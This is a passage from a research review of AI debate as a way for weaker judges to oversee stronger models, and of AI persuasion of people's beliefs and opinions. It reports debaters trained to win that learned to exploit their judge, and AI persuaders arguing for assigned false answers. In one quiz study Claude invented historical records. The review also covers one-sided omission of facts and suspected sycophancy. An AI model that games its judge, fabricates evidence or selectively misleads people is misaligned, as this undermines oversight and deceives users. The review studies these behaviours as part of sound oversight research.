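There is little evidence that selection made human judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters, based on GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, and people judging their debates were significantly less accurate, but those debaters were probably weaker readers too. Judges were also about equally accurate with either debater, although the two debaters' ratings differed by 139 points, more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and the best GPT-4-Turbo debater. In an early test with an older GPT-4 and no selection, human accuracy in debate was at least 86%, compared with 88% for the best of 16 arguments in the main test. The questions differed between the tests, so a modest benefit could have gone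 unnoticed.

The models also tended to concede when they were assigned a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues worked to reduce this, because a concession lets the judge pick the right answer without having to see through a false argument. They caution that debate might work less well with models that are more likely to deceive.

Selecting from 16 arguments also applies much weaker pressure than training a model to win. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematical problems with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

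### Questions without a hidden passage

A judge who hasn't read the story has to rely on the debaters. Debate has a weaker record on mathematics and science questions, where the judge can work on the answer without the debaters' help.

Before settling on the reading test, Khan and colleagues tried debate on ten sets of questions, with GPT-4 as both debaters and the judge. On nine of them, debate was less accurate than the best available method of asking the model directly. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. GPT-4's debates also didn't improve the accuracy of a weaker judge, Claude 2. On very difficult science questions, the debaters lacked the knowledge to make a persuasive case for either answer.

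Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, using weaker models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when they assigned the adviser's side at random. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* notes that debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered directly when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge. Beating consultancy is an easy test on such questions, because an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time can make a knowledgeable judge less accurate than having no adviser.

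The same paper cites a 2026 finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. This would explain why GPT-4 gained so little from debating itself. In the reading test, the debaters always know more than the judge because they have the story.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate. It examines whether a weak judge that sees both a problem and a stronger model's answer can decide if the answer deserves a reward in training. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill. Success rates in all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger.

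### Judges who already hold a view

Judges in the reading test almost never start with an opinion about the answer. Michael and colleagues found that before 91% of their debates, the judge gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. They warned that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions, or with judges who had strong views.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject people argue about. Experts had checked each claim against scientific articles, so it had a known answer. The researchers recruited 34 people who held mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. Each participant judged a claim true or false, took part in a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then judged the claim again. The AI had reference sources it could cite.

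Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Each condition had 448 sessions, but these came from only 68 people, so the results are less certain than if each session had involved a different person.

Participants with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.2). The paper's abstract describes these gaps as improvements, but debate itself raised accuracy about equally in both groups, by 6.9 points in the mainstream group and 7.0 in the sceptical one. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream participants 7.5 points less accurate and sceptics 5.0 points more accurate.

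In consultancy, a truthful adviser raised accuracy from about 62% to 84%, and a lying one lowered it from about 61% to 37%. The gain and the loss were nearly equal, so the correct side had no advantage, much as in the quiz study and the conspiracy experiments with a lone persuader. The same model raised accuracy overall when it had an opponent.

This is encouraging for factual claims within a political dispute, but the participants' convictions may not have been much of an obstacle. Sceptics started out almost as accurate as the others (62% compared with 64%), so people's general attitude to COVID-19 hardly predicted whether they would get a specific claim right. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes in masks could easily get that wrong, and could accept the correct answer without changing their mind about masks.

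Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges. On the COVID-19 claims, model judges that imitated particular people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a larger experiment with 507 people and no hidden passage. Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever operated commercially. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Each person saw only one session, which avoids the problem of repeated answers from the same people.

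Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (P = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The debate result looks better than it is because that group happened to start well below 50%, and simply guessing again would also have moved its accuracy up toward 50%. The final accuracy of the two groups differed by 8.9 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

Two other groups read a debate before discussing the claim with other people or with AI models. Their accuracy also rose during the debate stage, from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3% respectively, though neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy across all three groups rose from about 48% to 59%, which is a more dependable estimate than the headline figure. The discussions after the debate produced almost no further gain in accuracy.

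Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. When the judges were given no beliefs to start with, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Model judges are therefore unreliable substitutes for human ones, and neither the 2024 tournament nor the wider range of tasks that Kenton and colleagues studied can establish how people would respond.

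The table brings together the comparisons with human judges. The experiments used different questions and participants, so the useful comparison is across each row.

| Experiment | Debaters | Before or without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled people | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
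| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61% (adviser), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% (adviser), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

### When one debater uses rhetorical tricks

Hearing an opponent's arguments doesn't fully protect people from persuasive style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models debate which of two suspects committed the crime in a detective story. Both debaters had the story and were told not to invent facts. The researchers rewrote only one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, for example by making them longer or adding professional jargon.

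Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, earning a 50-cent bonus if they were right. Rewriting a side's arguments shifted verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 points (interval 2.9 to 14.2). The correct side had its arguments rewritten as often as the wrong side did, so the effects on accuracy should roughly cancel in this experiment, but people would be right less often if only the wrong side used such methods.

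Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the other. The 8.6 points therefore estimate the effect of deliberate manipulation that had already swayed a model judge, and ordinary debates may contain less manipulation. The opponent's arguments were also fixed in advance, so the opponent could not point out the tricks.

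Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but they used only four stories, and the order for each story was always the same. The culprits may have been easier to identify in the two stories where the correct side went first. Overall, judges were right only about half the time, even though the debaters could not invent evidence. The experiment had no consultancy group and no group that judged unaided, so it can't show whether the debates helped.

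### How these debates differ from opinion experiments

Most opinion experiments look more like consultancy than debate, with one persuader and nobody to object. Khan and colleagues found that persuasiveness reduced accuracy in consultancy, so the 2024 tournament's debate results may not mean that more persuasive AI would also leave people better informed about politics. The reading test differs from opinion experiments in several ways that could explain its better result, and researchers have tested some of them much more thoroughly than others.

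The effect of having an opponent has been studied the most, since every comparison of debate with consultancy tests it. Human judges were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate in three experiments, but debate showed no benefit when GPT-4 debated in 2023. Part of debate's advantage comes from hearing both cases. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes a "double consultancy", in which the judge hears an adviser for each answer but the advisers don't respond to each other. On easy questions, accuracy was 73.5% with one adviser, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On hard questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Hearing both sides therefore accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage on easy questions and a little over half on hard ones, and rebuttals added the rest.

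Checkable evidence is also a plausible explanation, but the direct test, which removed quotations, used a model judge. In the main tests, human judges were right 78% to 88% of the time in debates with verified quotations from a story, and 54% to 70% of the time in the later debates on scientific claims. That difference fits the explanation but can't confirm it, because the topics, the debaters and the judges' knowledge also changed. In a debate about a tax or the monarchy, a debater could quote verified statistics, but no single text contains everything relevant, and an opponent might not know what the debater had left out.

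A judge may also think more carefully when there is a reward for being right, but none of these experiments compared judges with and without one. Michael and colleagues used a leaderboard and Liu and colleagues a small bonus. People did much better with the leaderboard, but the two studies used entirely different material. Opinion experiments can't pay people for a correct answer to a contested proposition. Unlike a judge, who has to work out which answer is correct, the person being persuaded only reports how much they agree, and may feel no need to look for flaws in what they have heard.

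Researchers have compared judges with different prior beliefs but cannot randomly assign those beliefs. Rahman and colleagues found equal gains in both groups, which is some evidence that debate can work with people who distrust the accepted view. The claims in their study and in the 2026 experiment did not require anyone to give up a moral or political commitment, as arguments about abortion or the death penalty might.

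Debates scored by an audience resemble this design more than one-sided conversations do, because they have two sides and a third party. But they had no equivalent of the hidden story to limit what a debater could claim, and the link between persuasiveness and truth may depend on such a limit. Testing this with people would require claims that have an expert answer, arguments selected to differ in persuasiveness, and judges who hear them with and without an opposing debater. Rahman and colleagues have varied the opponent on suitable claims but not the persuasiveness of the arguments, while Khan and colleagues have varied persuasiveness, but on questions about science fiction.

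## What the winning arguments contain

Researchers have also searched debates and persuasive conversations for features that winning arguments share. Unlike a randomized experiment, which changes something about the persuader and measures whether opinions move further, a text analysis finds only what correlates with winning, which may not be what causes it. For example, winning messages might contain "maybe" less often because people who know a subject well hedge less and also give better reasons. In that case, deleting "maybe" from a bad argument wouldn't improve it. The analysis can also miss the real cause, because a program that counts words can't tell a good reason from a bad one.

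### Analytical and personal styles

In the GPT-4 debate trial, Salvi and colleagues analyzed the texts with LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and emotional language. GPT-4 scored much higher than the human debaters on analytical thinking. The humans used "I" and "you" more often and wrote longer texts that were easier to read. They also told more stories, expressed more support and trust, and appealed more to what they had in common with their opponent, while GPT-4 relied heavily on logic and factual knowledge.

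GPT-4's instructions to write briefly and avoid addressing its opponent partly explain the differences in length and pronouns.

GPT-4 wrote in much the same analytical style with and without personal data, so if the data helped, it did so through something these markers don't measure. If the data didn't help, the analytical style could still explain GPT-4's lead, but so could any other difference between GPT-4 and a person writing under time pressure.

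Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked the human persuaders in their study of expert persuaders what they had relied on, and reported the answers in the November revision, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In 71% of conversations, the persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or open questions rather than facts. These conversations were 6.0 points less persuasive than the AI's and no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. The persuaders chose their own approach, so each may have used the one that suited them. The 19-model study, which assigned strategies at random, is better evidence that facts help, but the later benchmark by Chen and colleagues didn't confirm this overall.

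### The conviction hypothesis

In the quiz study, Liu and colleagues suggested that Claude persuaded more people partly because it sounded more confident. Earlier research had found that people take confidence as a sign of knowledge. To test the idea, the researchers counted three classes of words in the persuaders' messages: maximizers such as "absolutely", which express the extreme of a scale; boosters such as "very", which express a high degree; and hedges such as "maybe", which express caution.

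They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step. Let $T$ be 1 if the persuader was Claude and 0 if it was a human, $M$ the number of maximizers per 100 words, and $C$ the quiz taker's compliance rate. Leaving out the error terms, the analysis fits two equations:

$$M = i_1 + aT, \qquad C = i_2 + c'T + bM.$$

The coefficient $a$ is how many more maximizers per 100 words Claude used than humans did, and $b$ is how much compliance rises with each additional maximizer per 100 words when the type of persuader stays the same. Their product, $ab$, is the part of Claude's lead that passes through maximizers, and $c'$ is the rest. Here $a$ was 0.15 and $b$ was 10.4, so maximizers accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's 8.8-point lead. Liu and colleagues tested each feature separately, and the table gives the results.

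| Feature | Claude compared with humans | Part of Claude's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizers | More | 1.53 | 0.77 to 2.77 |
| Boosters | Fewer | 0.05 | −0.77 to 0.94 |
| Hedges | Fewer | −0.41 | −1.19 to 0.32 |
| Total words | About five times as many | 6.54 | −0.02 to 12.20 |

When Liu and colleagues tested these features together, along with emotional tone, only the estimate for maximizers was significant, at 1.41 points. They concluded that length alone was not enough to explain Claude's success. But the estimate for length was more than three times as large, at 4.84 points, and was not significant because its interval was so wide (−1.42 to 10.89). Claude averaged 70 words per question and humans 14, a gap so large that it is hard to separate the effect of a long message from the effect of talking to Claude.

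The evidence for conviction is also weaker than the narrow interval makes it look. Liu and colleagues randomized who the persuader was, but not which words it used, so $b$ is only a correlation. A persuader might write "totally" because the other person has already agreed. The effect is also small: 0.15 extra maximizers per 100 words is about one extra word in Claude's side of a ten-question quiz, and a single "absolutely" probably didn't win many people over. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, maximizers may be a proxy for some other feature of Claude's writing.

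The word lists are a rough measure of confidence too. The discussion gives "definitely" as an example of a maximizer, but it isn't among the eight words on the published list, so Claude's two uses of it in a sample conversation about Edvard Munch would not have counted. The boosters include "so", "right" and "well", which often have nothing to do with emphasis.

DeepSeek's maximizers also predicted compliance. But DeepSeek used them more often than Claude did and was less persuasive overall, so they can't explain why Claude was more persuasive.

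### A second test with expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the same three classes of word in their conversations about policy. The AI used fewer maximizers and boosters than the human persuaders, but also fewer hedges. Adjusting for all three did not reduce its lead in persuasiveness.

This is good evidence that emphatic words don't explain the AI's lead in those conversations, but it doesn't show that they have no effect. If maximizers persuade people and the AI used fewer of them, then $b$ is positive and $a$ is negative, so the AI led despite its vocabulary. The two studies' results conflict on whether conviction explains the AI's advantage, but conviction could still help in both, or the correlation in the quiz could be misleading.

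Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results. The expert study used newer models and told them to supply information, while the quiz study told Claude to be brief and casual. A 294-word message full of facts probably has fewer emphatic adverbs per 100 words than a chatty one. The difference in tasks may matter more. Quiz takers had to guess whether their partner knew the name of Darwin's ship, and a confident tone is some evidence that it did. Nobody can know in the same way whether Britain should keep the monarchy, so sounding certain may be less convincing.

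A difference in measurement is a less likely explanation because both studies counted the same classes of word. Both counts could miss conviction, though, because a persuader can sound completely certain by stating one fact after another without using any word on the lists. Researchers could test conviction more directly by giving a model a fixed set of facts and randomly assigning it to present them confidently or cautiously.

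### Arguments that changed minds on Reddit

Research on human arguments provides a comparison that doesn't depend on how anyone instructed a model. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, analyzed more than 20,000 discussions on r/changemyview, the forum where the Zurich researchers later posted AI arguments. For each successful reply, they found the unsuccessful reply to the same post with the most similar vocabulary. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in two replies, excluding common words such as "the", their similarity is

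$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words they contain altogether. The two replies in a pair therefore tended to make similar points to the same person, so comparing them mostly tests how a case was presented.

Longer replies won more often. A program given only word counts picked the winner in 60% of pairs from the opening replies alone, and in 66% from everything the challenger wrote in the exchange. To find out what else distinguished the winners, Tan and colleagues cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. The winning replies still had more links and calmer language, and their content words differed more from those in the original post.

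The difference in content words between a reply and the post was the most informative feature. Measures of word overlap between the two predicted the winner 65% of the time, and did almost as well on the shortened replies. Tan and colleagues suggest that different content words can signal new information or a new perspective. If so, a winning reply adds something the post's author hadn't considered.

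Successful replies also contained more hedges, whereas the conviction hypothesis would predict fewer. But longer replies contain more of most kinds of word, and the difference in hedges was no longer significant after the cut.

Some back-and-forth with the original poster was associated with success, but none of the 129 challengers who replied six or more times in one exchange changed the poster's mind. Persistence may not have hurt them, since an exchange is likely to last that long only if the poster keeps disagreeing. Tan and colleagues make no causal claims about their findings, and they did not examine the kinds of reasoning people used. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) reports that no earlier work had examined whether specific persuasion strategies help identify winning arguments.

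### Separating the argument from its wording

Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to separate the strength of an argument from the style of its delivery. They used 118 public debates between experts, in which the side that gained more audience votes won. They give the example of a debate about abolishing the death penalty, where the execution of innocent people is a better subject for the abolitionists than for their opponents, however well either side speaks.

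A program divided each debate into subtopics, about 14 on average, and a statistical model labeled each subtopic strong or weak for each side. The training data did not mark which subtopics were strong. To predict the winner of each debate, the model learned from the other 117 debates which wording tends to go with strong and weak subtopics, then used this to label the subtopics in that debate.

This model predicted 87 debates correctly (73.7%), compared with 78 (66.1%) for one that used the same features of wording but didn't estimate strength. The difference was statistically significant, but the true gain may be smaller because the model's accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 73.7%, depending on which subtopics were initially labeled strong and whether a subtopic could be labeled strong for both sides. The model also inferred strength from wording, so its better predictions could partly come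 from a more flexible analysis of style.

As a more independent check, three human annotators read arguments from 20 of the debates without knowing who had won. Among the subtopics that made sense to them, they rated 44.4% as strong for the winning side and 30.1% as strong for the losing side. They often disagreed about individual subtopics (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but all three found more strong subtopics on the winning side. This is reasonable evidence that audiences respond to the content of a case as well as its delivery. It also fits the Llama debates, in which the model presented its case better but won only about half the verdicts.

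When changing the subject, winners were also more likely than losers to move to a subtopic that was strong for their side (61.4% of the time, compared with 53.6%). Debaters tended to say "we" and use concrete, formal words on strong subtopics, and they used more emotionally intense language on weak ones, which is consistent with the calmer tone of successful replies on Reddit.

Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that debate winners often take up points their opponents have raised. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, however, open rebuttal was associated with less attitude change. One possible reason is that a debater rebuts an opponent in front of an audience, while a chatbot rebuts the person it is trying to persuade.

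### Which qualities could also mark a correct argument

The table sorts the candidate qualities by the kind of evidence for them.

| Quality | Support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Conflicting | Maximizers predicted compliance in the quiz, but the AI beat expert persuaders while using fewer of them |
| Analytical style | Correlational for style, conflicting for facts | GPT-4 wrote more analytically than its human opponents; instructions to supply facts helped in one large experiment but not overall in another |
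| Length | Experimental, but not isolated | Limiting the AI's length and speed together removed its lead over coached debaters; longer replies won on Reddit |
| Responsiveness | Experimental for conversation, conflicting for rebuttal | Conversations moved people further than written messages; rebuttal went with winning debates but with less change in one-to-one chats |
| Argument strength | Correlational | Annotators who didn't know the results found more strong subtopics on the winning side |

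An AI that defends whichever side it is assigned has little reason to sound surer when it is right, though people may sometimes do so. Its conviction is therefore probably not a useful sign of correctness, especially in the quiz study, where Claude was instructed never to reveal that it was arguing for a wrong answer.

Longer and more analytical messages can include more evidence, but that evidence may be false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. When they analyzed the number of words and the number of claims together, the number of claims had the stronger association, so long messages may persuade mainly because they contain more claims.

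Responsiveness is more closely tied to truth when two sides argue, because a rebuttal can expose an error. In the reading test, letting two advisers answer each other made judges slightly more accurate on hard questions. A lone persuader can use responsiveness to defend a lie. Claude told one quiz taker that Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation. When the quiz taker asked which historical documents showed this, Claude described monastery records that listed him as "Brother Luther".

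Argument strength seems the most likely of the five to correlate with being correct, since good evidence should usually be easier to find for a true claim. But Wang and colleagues measured how persuasive a subtopic was, not whether the claims about it were true. For example, one abolitionist said that 4.1% of people convicted in capital cases were innocent. The risk of executing an innocent person would probably be a persuasive subtopic for abolitionists even if that figure were wrong.

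## Measures that stand in for correctness on contested questions

When someone changes their mind about the death penalty, there is no agreed correct answer to show whether the change was for the better. Researchers have used three substitutes: whether the persuader's factual claims were true, whether opinion moved the way it does when people deliberate at length, and whether people came away knowing more. A persuader can do well on any of these measures and still mislead people.

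### The accuracy of the claims

An invented statistic misleads people even if they end up with a reasonable opinion, so false claims are a bad sign whatever the right answer is. It therefore matters that Hackenburg and colleagues found lower accuracy where models were more persuasive. But true claims alone don't make a change of opinion a good one.

Scoring an argument by the accuracy of its statements doesn't account for facts the persuader leaves out. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) lists true and false statements about British politics. The true statements about immigration include two that favour tighter rules: most studies find that migrants from outside the EU make a net negative contribution to the economy, and housing asylum seekers costs at least £8 million a day. Two others favour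 looser rules: European migrants have recently paid more in tax than they received in benefits, and the official forecaster expects national debt to be 30% lower if migration is high. A persuader could use either pair and leave out the other, and a fact-checker working from this list would score both arguments as 100% accurate.

The other problem is that people may agree about a policy's effects but disagree about whether to adopt it because their values differ. Expert consensus can serve as an answer key for some policy questions, as in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, where ChatGPT argued for the view most academic economists hold. But two people may both know that community sentences don't lead to much more reoffending than equivalent prison sentences, and still want different sentences because one thinks prison is for rehabilitation and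 the other thinks it is for punishment. If a chatbot persuades one of them to adopt the other's view of what prison is for, a fact-check can't show whether that was an improvement.

### Deliberation as the standard

A deliberative poll measures what a cross-section of the public thinks about an issue before and after studying and discussing it. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. Participants read briefing materials that the organizers have vetted for balance, talk in small groups with people who may disagree with them, and question experts from competing sides. According to its executive summary, the 2019 poll *America in One Room* brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend, while a control group of 844 answered the same questionnaires.

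*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses such polls to judge the influence of AI. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need to agree only that deliberation is a legitimate way to change opinion, not on which way opinion should move. They took 65 proposals from four American polls with 2,460 participants in total. Of these, 29 concern US policy, such as a wealth tax, and 36 concern how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should be as humanlike as possible. They left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll on it.

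They then ran a preregistered experiment, with the design and main questions published in advance. Each of 4,088 Americans rated proposals on one of 12 topics from 0 to 10, talked with one of six models and rated the proposals again. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Three quarters of participants discussed their topic, for about 10 minutes on average, and the rest chatted about travel. Unlike the persuaders in most of the experiments described so far, the models were not assigned a side. Their only instruction in the policy discussions was not to reveal their name or maker.

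Let $d_k$ be the average change of opinion on proposal $k$ in the deliberative poll and $m_k$ the average change after talking with a model. The correlation between them is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k (d_k - \bar{d})(m_k - \bar{m})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (d_k - \bar{d})^2 \, \sum_k (m_k - \bar{m})^2}},$$

which is positive if the proposals that gained most support in the polls also tended to gain most in the conversations.

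| Proposals | Average size of individual change after discussion | P value for the match with the polls, discussion | P value, travel chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy (29) | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot behaviour (36) | 1.30 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The correlation was positive and statistically significant in both sets, but only moderate. If the proposals were independent, these P values would correspond to correlations of about 0.4, and the polls would account for a little under a fifth of the variation in how far the conversations moved opinion. These figures are rough because proposals on the same topic are related. Hewitt and colleagues point out that random error in both sets of averages weakens the correlation, so the true correlation is probably stronger.

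They attribute the match to discussing the topic, because the travel group showed no significant match. That may be right, but the travel group was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier and a match would have been harder to detect.

A positive correlation also doesn't mean that opinions moved in the same direction. Suppose deliberation changed support for three proposals by −1, −2 and −3 points, and a chatbot changed it by +3, +2 and +1. The correlation would be a perfect 1, even though deliberation lowered support for all three proposals and the chatbot raised it.

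People's opinions also spread out more after they talked with a model. The standard deviation rose by about 0.1 points in both sets of proposals, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group (P = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't shrink after the conversations (+0.03, P = 0.71), so a chatbot can move the average opinion much as deliberation does without bringing opponents closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

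The six models had similar effects on opinions. Only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets, showed a significant difference between models (P = 0.01), and 12 tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 11% of the time. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could have missed fairly large differences. Participants rated DeepSeek's replies as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5's significantly lower on most of these qualities, even though the two models' effects on opinions did not detectably differ.

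### When the deliberators are wrong

Deliberating groups can make mistakes, and whoever writes their briefing materials can steer them. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to choose what to include and that no choice is completely free of bias. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add that the benchmark assumes another random sample of the public would not have reached dramatically different conclusions.

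It also assumes that people in the polls changed their minds mainly for good reasons. The evidence that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites on this is fairly encouraging but partly comes from very small groups. Neblo (2007) found that influence in five deliberations followed networks of respect, not friendship. Research from 2014 found that statements backed by reasons changed more opinions, while a 2024 experiment with 65 people found that personal experiences had a significant effect. A personal experience can be relevant evidence, but one vivid story can also persuade people more than better evidence does.

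In reply, the paper makes a modest claim for the benchmark. It does not present a perfect correlation as ideal, and it advises against training models to achieve one. It treats a correlation of zero or below as a warning, and recommends investigating any proposal on which a model and a poll diverge widely. It accepts that the model may sometimes be the better influence, for example because the model supplies information the deliberators lacked.

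This is a good defence of the benchmark as a warning system. It also means that a divergence on one proposal can't show whether the model or the poll misled people, so someone has to read the arguments to find out.

### A conversation that passes one test and fails the other

One of the 65 proposals is for the government to give every adult $1,000 a month. Suppose a chatbot discusses it with a hundred people and describes a trial, reported by The 19th (2024), in which volunteers received that amount. Recipients were 5% more likely to report having a budget, and some told the researchers they could stop living paycheck to paycheck. Suppose also that the chatbot offers no other evidence, and average support rises from 4.5 to 6 out of 10.

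These claims are accurate, so the conversation passes a fact-check. But the chatbot didn't mention that giving the grants to the roughly 260 million adults in the United States would cost about $3.1 trillion a year. It also didn't mention that a trial with a limited number of people can't show what would happen to taxes and prices if everyone received the money.

Suppose that people in a deliberative poll hear about both the benefits and the cost, and their average support falls from 4.5 to 3.5. (All the support figures here are invented.) The chatbot moved people in the opposite direction, so it fails the comparison on this proposal. Its listeners could still be right, since the deliberators may have given the cost too much weight, but the difference gives researchers a reason to read the transcripts, where they would find that the chatbot left out the cost.

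### Gain in knowledge

The chatbot's listeners would also do better on a quiz about the trial. Kroner Dale and colleagues recommend supplementing their benchmark with a test of whether AI affects belief in true information. But the result depends heavily on which facts the test includes.

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a test of this kind with 1,147 UK residents. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They researched two of these topics, chosen at random, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an internet search engine, then rated the statements again. If $\Delta T$ and $\Delta F$ are the changes in agreement with true and false statements, the gain in knowledge is

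$$K = (\Delta T - \Delta F)_{\text{researched}} - (\Delta T - \Delta F)_{\text{not researched}}.$$

Subtracting the change on the other two topics removes the effect of simply answering twice.

In Luettgau and colleagues' statistical model, the gain was 0.26 on the log-odds scale (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32), and chatbots differed from search by only 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13). The researchers concluded that the two are equally effective. But they had decided in advance to count only differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and the interval extends well beyond that range on both sides. By a rough calculation, people could have learned anywhere from about 30% less with a chatbot than with search to about two thirds more. The experiment gives good evidence that people learn from chatbots, but not that they learn the same amount as from search.

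Other comparisons of chatbots with conventional sources had mixed results. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found no substantive difference between ChatGPT and Google in how much people learned about crime rates and vaccine safety. Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, found that Californian voters answered in-depth questions better with a chatbot than with a digital voter guide. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* reports experiments in which people gained shallower knowledge from chatbot summaries than from web links.

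Asking people how much they learned is not a reliable substitute for testing them. In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, people who used GPT-4o reported learning more than those who used Google News but were worse at recognizing misinformation.

A proper test can still reward one-sided teaching. With the immigration statements, a persuader who taught only the two facts that favour tighter rules would raise scores as much as one who taught a fact from each side. The answer key can also be wrong, in which case people who learned the correct facts would lose marks. Luettgau and colleagues mark as true the claim that renewables provide 50% of UK energy, which is roughly right for electricity but far too high for all energy. They mark as false the claim that some scientists have said lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, although some have.

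### Knowledge and opinion in the same people

Luettgau and colleagues measured political opinions as well as knowledge. Researching a topic made participants agree more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones (0.23, interval 0.13 to 0.33), with no detectable difference between chatbots and search. On average, participants became both better informed and more progressive, but this doesn't show that the facts changed their opinions. The published analyses treat the two outcomes separately, so they don't show whether the people who learned most also changed their opinions most.

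Knowledge can also rise with little change in political preferences. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which Semra Sevi and colleagues had nearly 2,900 young Americans with no party affiliation talk to a chatbot about where the parties stood. Participants' knowledge improved by about 13 percentage points on the issues they cared about and about 4 points on others, but the conversations had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote. The chatbot was designed to be neutral, so this result doesn't show what would happen with one that tried to persuade people.

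In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to flatter participants' existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen stance using only true information. Neither instruction detectably affected participants' knowledge, and the researchers concluded that neither changed people's views more than an ordinary chatbot did. That conclusion is doubtful for the persuasive version, because the AI argued for each of two opposing stances about half the time and the published statistical model has no term for which stance it argued. If the AI moved people towards whichever stance it argued, the opposite shifts would have cancelled out. Sorting participants by the stance the AI argued would show whether it persuaded them, and comparing each person's change of opinion with what they learned would show whether the two were related.

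## Human attitude change as a training reward

Researchers can make an AI more persuasive by training it with a reward based on how far it moves people's opinions, much as ordinary chatbot training rewards responses people prefer. In the 19-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a system for this purpose on 56,283 conversations. It made open models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

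### From a survey answer to a reward

The first step is to turn attitude shift into a score. If $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{post}}$ are a listener's ratings before and after a conversation, from 0 to 100, the simplest reward is

$$r = s\,(b_{\text{post}} - b_{\text{pre}}),$$

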